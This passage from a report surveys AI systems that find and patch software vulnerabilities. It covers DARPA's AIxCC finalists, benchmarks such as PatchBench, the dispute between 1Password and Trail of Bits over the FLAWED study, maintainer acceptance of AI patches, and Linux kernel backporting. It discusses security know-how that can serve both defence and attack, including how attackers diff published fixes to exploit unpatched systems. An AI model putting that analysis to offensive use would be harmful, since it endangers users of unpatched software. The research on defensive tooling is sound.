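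DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task. A success could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on an alert or a bundle, so this is not the price of a repaired flaw. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, which implies about 2,360 successes at that rate. Zhang and colleagues' counts add up to roughly 430 correct submissions without duplicates, so DARPA probably included duplicates. The teams patched 43 planted and 11 real flaws, at an average of about $6,600 each, although seven teams were paying to search for the same flaws. By November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* had reported a single run that validated and drafted patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each.

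### Why the ranking says little about technique

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to how reliably their systems kept running. This explanation is more believable because several of these researchers belong to Team Atlanta, and it plays down their own technical lead.

Atlantis scored throughout the final. Buttercup and Theori's system kept pace at first and then almost stopped scoring. The most likely cause is a Wireshark challenge whose compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main scheduler ran out of memory, and the system then produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and nothing else. Even Atlantis failed on every Apache POI challenge. Trail of Bits had already seen in a practice round how fragile such a system can be. A problem with the length of a file name stopped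 Buttercup after three challenges. When the company later reran the round, Buttercup succeeded on every challenge.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well simpler methods would have done. Over three runs, ordinary fuzzing without a language model found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours per harness. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only four of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter formats. When the researchers supplied the proofs, a simple patching agent correctly repaired 31 flaws and Claude Code repaired 33. They conclude that a system applying these basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

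Language models helped find flaws that ordinary fuzzing missed. The finalists found 22 of the 29 flaws in this group, and 15 of the 22 were in challenges that showed the systems a recent change to the code. A model can read the change and work out which input would reach it. Models also produced inputs that had to match a text pattern or decompress correctly, which random changes rarely achieve. They did worse when an input had to pass through several steps of encryption and encoding, because small errors accumulated.

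The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws for the contest, basing them on old ones, so that models could not have learned the answers in training. This made the test fairer but may have made it easier. Stenberg found the curl flaws "rather straight forward". Several were in made-up features, including one for a protocol called "totallyfineprotocl". He had not looked closely at the other projects and acknowledged that their flaws might be harder.

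The systems also had the advantage of existing harnesses. Many real projects have none, and someone has to write one before a system like these can start fuzzing. The organisers included five challenges without harnesses in the final but did not score them. The results therefore apply best to projects that already have good fuzzing set-ups.

### What happened to the systems

The finalists had to publish their systems as open source to collect their prizes. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) described all seven systems as "largely unusable" outside the teams that built them. The published systems relied on the contest's cloud set-up, which no longer existed, and Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines. Some teams had also released simpler versions. Trail of Bits' simpler version of Buttercup runs on a laptop with 16 GB of memory and can find and patch a planted sample flaw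 in under ten minutes (*Buttercup is now open-source!*, 2025).

Chin and colleagues, mostly from Georgia Tech, built OSS-CRS, a common platform that runs parts of different systems on one machine. They moved three of Atlantis's bug-finding modules to it and tried them on eight open-source projects, with 24 hours and $50 of model use for each run. The modules found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them severe. When the paper appeared, the projects' maintainers had fixed three of the ten and had not yet responded to six.

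The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, adopted the OSS-CRS platform in April 2026 (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). By 20 April, the platform's developers had added the bug-finding parts of all the finalists' systems, according to OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026). At OpenSSF's July meeting, a participant compared the platform with newer AI agents that look for one kind of bug across many projects. The comparison showed that OSS-CRS could not carry knowledge from one project to another, choose its own targets or resume an interrupted search.

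DARPA also offered the finalists $1.4 million to use their systems on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and had earned $830,000. They had to adapt their systems to handle real flaws and a wider range of inputs, and to write reports that were easy to read.

Woeste gives later figures for individual teams, and these may overlap with DARPA's total. The fourth-placed team's system, FuzzingBrain, found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, and nine of them had fixes. The team 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components and ten more in other software.

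Operators of critical infrastructure, whom DARPA most wanted to help, have been slower to adopt the systems. In May 2026 Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that it had agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators thought their own security staff were enough, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success with medical devices through a partnership with the US health department, and says the work has fixed many vulnerabilities. But it had to build a new system, because device makers' software usually comes as machine code, without the source code that Buttercup reads.

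## Are AI-written patches correct, and do they reach users?

A patch can pass a cyber reasoning system's automatic checks and still let other inputs trigger the flaw, or change what the program does for ordinary users. Even a correct patch protects nobody until a maintainer (someone who reviews and releases changes to an open-source project) accepts it and users install it.

### A patch in the wrong place

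*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch of this kind for CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in mruby, a compact version of the programming language Ruby.

Mruby's compiler translates a program into simple instructions, and its virtual machine carries them out. When a program calls a function with 14 or fewer arguments (the values it passes to the function), the compiler gives each argument its own slot. With 15 or more, it packs them into an array and puts the array in a single slot. The virtual machine counts the arguments and, if there are 15 or more, reads them from an array.

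The compiler got one case wrong. In some assignments, a keyword argument and the assigned value take up two extra slots, so 13 ordinary arguments make 15 and need packing. A later check in the compiler used 14 instead and left them unpacked. The virtual machine counted 15, so it treated an ordinary value as the address of an array and read memory it should not have.

Mruby's developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An AI agent, working from a crash report that pointed to the virtual machine, added a check there that the value was an array. The original input no longer caused a crash, but the check protected only one of several routines that read arguments, and a similar assignment to part of an array could still read out of bounds. The patched program can also give a wrong answer without crashing. If the first argument is an array, it passes the check, and the virtual machine treats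 its contents as the whole argument list.

This mistake is common. The mruby flaw comes from SEC-bench, an older benchmark of 300 known flaws that tests each patch only against the original crashing input. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the benchmark's tasks. In 92 tasks, the developers had fixed the flaw outside the functions named in the crash report, but Codex changed one of the named functions in 64% of those tasks.

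### Contest flaws, reviewed by hand

Reviewing patches by hand can catch errors that a rerun misses, but it takes a lot of work. For *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), members of Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's contest, tested ten combinations of coding agent and model, all current in February 2026, on the 63 flaws planted for the final. For each flaw, the agent received the project's code, a crashing input and the crash log. It had up to three attempts, each followed by automatic checks like those in the contest. The team then reviewed all 630 results by hand.

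The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 flaws and the weakest about 36, compared with 33 for Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. But even for the best combination, about 20% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong, down from about 38% in 2025.

The reviewers found 145 wrong patches in all and sorted them by type of error, with some patches counted more than once:

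- **Changed behaviour (55).** Several agents added a necessary check for a missing value but also made the function stop early, so it skipped the rest of its work.
- **Symptom treated instead of cause (38).** Some agents enlarged a buffer when they should have corrected the miscalculated length.
- **Check too weak (28).** One check was meant to prevent huge memory requests but still allowed some.
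- **Misplaced trust in a function (15).** In Wireshark, many agents relied on a length stated in the network packet, which the attacker controls.
- **Wrong strategy (15).** In a variant of a flaw in the logging library Log4j, many agents restricted a dangerous lookup feature to certain protocols. The correct fix was to disable it.

In four more cases, the reviewers disagreed about whether the patch was right.

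Team Atlanta then tried to filter out wrong patches by having GPT-5.3 Codex compare patches from different agents, all of which had passed the automatic checks, and pick the one it rated most likely to be correct. This produced more correct repairs than any single agent for almost every number of candidates. Three candidates worked best on average, and adding more raised the cost without reliably helping. A correct patch tends to stand out beside one that adds redundant checks or touches unrelated code, but the method can't help when every candidate is wrong.

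Each combination ran only once, so small differences between them may be chance. The organisers had also chosen the flaws for variety, not difficulty.

### PatchBench's stricter checks

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to test harder cases, using 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. In each task, as in the mruby case, the proper repair lies outside the functions named in the crash report. PatchBench scores therefore measure how well agents fix flaws whose cause is hard to locate, and agents should do better on a typical flaw.

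The researchers also wanted to stop models from reproducing published fixes from memory. On SEC-bench, about 25% of the patches from three leading agents closely resembled the developers' own, compared with 11% when the same models saw only the faulty code and could not run anything. Shen and colleagues suspect that seeing more of a project helps an agent recall a fix from its training data. It may also just help the agent find the obvious repair, since two people adding the same missing length check would often write nearly the same line. The researchers therefore moved each old flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it, so that the published fix no longer fitted.

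Shen and colleagues also tested patches more thoroughly. *AutoPatchBench*, which Meta released in 2025, already did more than replay one crash. It added more fuzzing and compared the patched program's internal state with that of a correctly repaired version. Shen and colleagues object that comparing internal states can reject good patches, because two programs can behave identically with different internal states. PatchBench fuzzes each vulnerable program for 20 minutes to collect more inputs that trigger the same flaw, and the patched program must survive all of them. On harmless inputs, it must avoid new memory errors and give the same output as a version the researchers repaired. It must also pass the project's own tests. The table shows seven of the 11 agents.

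| Agent | Stops the original crash | Stops all related crashes | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

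The older GPT-5 looks about as good as the leaders when patches only have to stop the original crash, but it falls about 17 points behind Codex when they must pass the full checks. There were 67 tasks that no agent solved. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task only increased Codex's score from 59.2% to 61.5%.

Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check. Of these, 41 added a local check that other inputs could get around. Some agents deleted working features. For example, Buttercup stopped an overflow in nDPI, a tool for analysing network traffic, by removing all the code that extracted details about encrypted connections.

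The three contest systems did worse than general coding agents, even when they used the same models. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to designs made for weaker models. For example, one of Atlantis's patching agents is allowed to change only one function, which now limits models that can explore a whole project. Buttercup often failed to retrieve the code it needed.

Even these checks let some bad patches through. The researchers reviewed the Codex patches that passed by hand and found that 7.1% only partly fixed the cause of the flaw, which would lower Codex's score to about 55%. Developers can't fully copy PatchBench's method, because it compares each patch with a correct one, and a newly discovered flaw has no correct patch yet. They can compare the patched program with the vulnerable one, but a patch that rightly changes the program's behaviour will look wrong.

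### The dispute over 1Password's study

The lowest success rate comes from *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (FLAWED), a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet for the password-manager company 1Password. They chose six serious flaws whose official fixes changed several files, functions or code paths. The flaws were in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim and three other programs. All became public between March and May 2026, too recently for the models to have seen the fixes in training.

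1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per flaw, using nine prompts and three set-ups. The researchers discarded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix, and had the two models grade the rest. Only 26.0% of the patches were clean fixes. Another 20.1% removed the flaw but changed unrelated behaviour, and 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one or did both.

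In *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*, Trail of Bits (2026) objected to the 26% figure. Two of the nine prompts, which produced 22% of the data, told the agents to apply the wrong fix. In 36% of the trials, the agents were not allowed to build or run the code. The rate of clean fixes ranged from 3% to 60% across the six flaws, so the average depends heavily on which flaws the researchers picked. After excluding the trials with wrong instructions or no testing, Trail of Bits found that 86% of the remaining patches (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the supplied exploit.

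That 86% is an upper bound on the share of correct patches, because a patch only had to block one exploit to count. On PatchBench, the leading agents passed the same test 97% of the time, but fewer than 60% of their patches were correct. 1Password had also told agents with an exploit to stop once their patch blocked it. Trail of Bits acknowledges that blocking the exploit does not show that the repair is complete, and *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026) calls the figure "far too generous" as a measure of success.

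The grading was also unreliable. The two models disagreed on 36.8% of the patches. In ActiveMQ, a messaging program, 8% of verdicts penalised a change that a correct fix needed to make. Other errors made the patches look better than they were. The official Linux fix contained a mistake that 248 AI patches repeated, and the automatic grader detected it in only 24 of them. Better grading could therefore raise or lower the 26% figure.

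1Password replies that it was modelling conditions developers plausibly face, including default settings, limited budgets and mistaken information about a flaw. Clean fixes rose to 31% when the guidance was all correct and fell to 15% when it was wrong. The 31% figure addresses the complaint about misleading prompts, but not those about the choice of flaws or the ban on testing. 1Password accepts that its constraints may have held the agents back, and has published all 6,480 patches so that others can check them.

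Both sides have something at stake. Trail of Bits runs the patching project Patch the Planet with OpenAI, and the FLAWED paper criticised two of the project's patches. For 1Password, the study was a new research team's first project, and it attracted wide news coverage. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, points out that the paper's three authors all came to 1Password from Trail of Bits, where she also used to work. She criticises the paper for overlooking earlier research, including Meta's benchmark.

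PatchBench is a better guide than FLAWED to how current agents handle difficult flaws, because it covers far more of them and tests patches by running them. Its university team received gifts from OpenAI, but its results do little to promote AI patching. The most useful result in FLAWED is the drop from 31% to 15%, which shows how much damage a mistaken diagnosis can do.

People also write faulty patches. Trail of Bits reviewed its clients' first fixes for 2,265 vulnerabilities and found that 12.5% did not fully resolve the problem, even though the developers knew their own software and had detailed reports to work from. This figure can't be compared directly with the AI results, because the flaws were different and Trail of Bits checked only whether the reported problem was gone.

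### From a finding to an accepted fix

Most of what an AI system flags never becomes a patch. In a pilot of Microsoft's MDASH with GitHub, thousands of raw findings yielded 99 checked reports. Anthropic, which runs Project Glasswing to secure important software with its models, wrote in May 2026 that progress now depends on "how quickly we can verify, disclose, and patch".

Patch the Planet shows what happens next. AI agents write the patches, and Trail of Bits' engineers direct the work, check the results and submit them as pull requests, proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge, revise or reject. By 14 September 2026, maintainers had decided on 186 of them:

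| Outcome | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| Merged with the original security fix | 91 |
| Merged after changes to the security fix | 33 |
| Merged, unclear whether the fix changed | 2 |
| Closed because other work replaced it | 36 |
| Closed for reasons of policy, scope or upkeep | 14 |
| Rejected on technical grounds | 4 |
| Closed as a duplicate or for other reasons | 6 |

About two thirds of Patch the Planet's patches were merged, and very few failed for technical reasons. For ordinary bug fixes, METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed a benchmark's tests. Agents from 2024 and 2025 wrote those patches and had no chance to respond to feedback, whereas Patch the Planet had engineers to correct mistakes before and during review.

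Some mistakes still got past both engineers and maintainers. In October, Trail of Bits rechecked more than 130 merged patches and confirmed 21 regressions (changes that broke something that used to work), or about one for every six patches. Sixteen affected what the software did, four affected building or testing it, and one affected its speed. None broke a security protection. An AI agent did the initial search and proposed 58 regressions, 37 of which engineers ruled out as false alarms.

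### The load on maintainers

The Institute for Security and Technology warned in 2023 that the people who respond to security reports were already overloaded, and the number of reports has since jumped. The OpenInfra Foundation, which hosts open-source cloud software, issued 20 security advisories in one quarter of 2026, compared with two in all of 2025, according to Resilient Cyber (2026). For each real flaw, maintainers (many of them volunteers) have to confirm the report, agree on a fix, test it and arrange its release.

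A report that comes with a good patch can save some of this work. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that judging a complicated patch takes at least as much understanding as writing one. If so, a wrong patch wastes a maintainer's time. Their argument is weaker for simple flaws, such as a missing length check, where a reviewer can see at a glance that the patch adds the check.

Some critical software has no active maintainer. More than 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have founded Akrites, a Linux Foundation project that will act as "maintainer of last resort" for such software. It promises money, engineers and a shared team to respond to security incidents.

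### Fixes that never reach older versions

A merged fix appears in the newest version of the source code, which few people run. About 95% of Ubuntu Linux installations, for example, use long-term releases that change as little as possible. Someone has to adapt each fix to the older code, a job called backporting, and then check that it causes no new problems there. Because this work is slow and earns little credit, many fixes are never backported.

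Trail of Bits counted the resulting gap in the Linux kernel on 18 September 2026. The oldest supported version, 5.10, lacked fixes for 2,006 CVEs that developers had already fixed in newer versions, and version 6.18 lacked fixes for 337. The counts are rough and don't show how many of these flaws an attacker could exploit.

AI is better suited to backporting than to writing new patches, because a reviewed fix already exists and the agent only has to adapt it. Trail of Bits uses Codex to find missing fixes, adapt them and run tests, and its engineers review the results before submitting them. A simple backport now takes about 30 minutes of a person's attention and a harder one about three hours, not counting regression testing or the maintainers' review. By 29 October, the project had helped deliver fixes for 149 CVEs to stable versions of the kernel. It began with fixes that needed no adapting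 and is only slowly moving on to complex ones, so the remaining backlog will be harder to clear.

Delays in getting patches to users matter more now that attackers have AI tools too. A published fix shows where the flaw was, so an attacker can compare the old and new code and work out how to exploit systems that have not been updated. An AI agent can do much of that analysis and can also search old versions for flaws. In one recent case, Linux developers fixed CVE-2026-98432, a critical flaw in the kernel's networking code that attackers could exploit over the internet, but weeks later Linux distributions had still not passed the fix on to their users.
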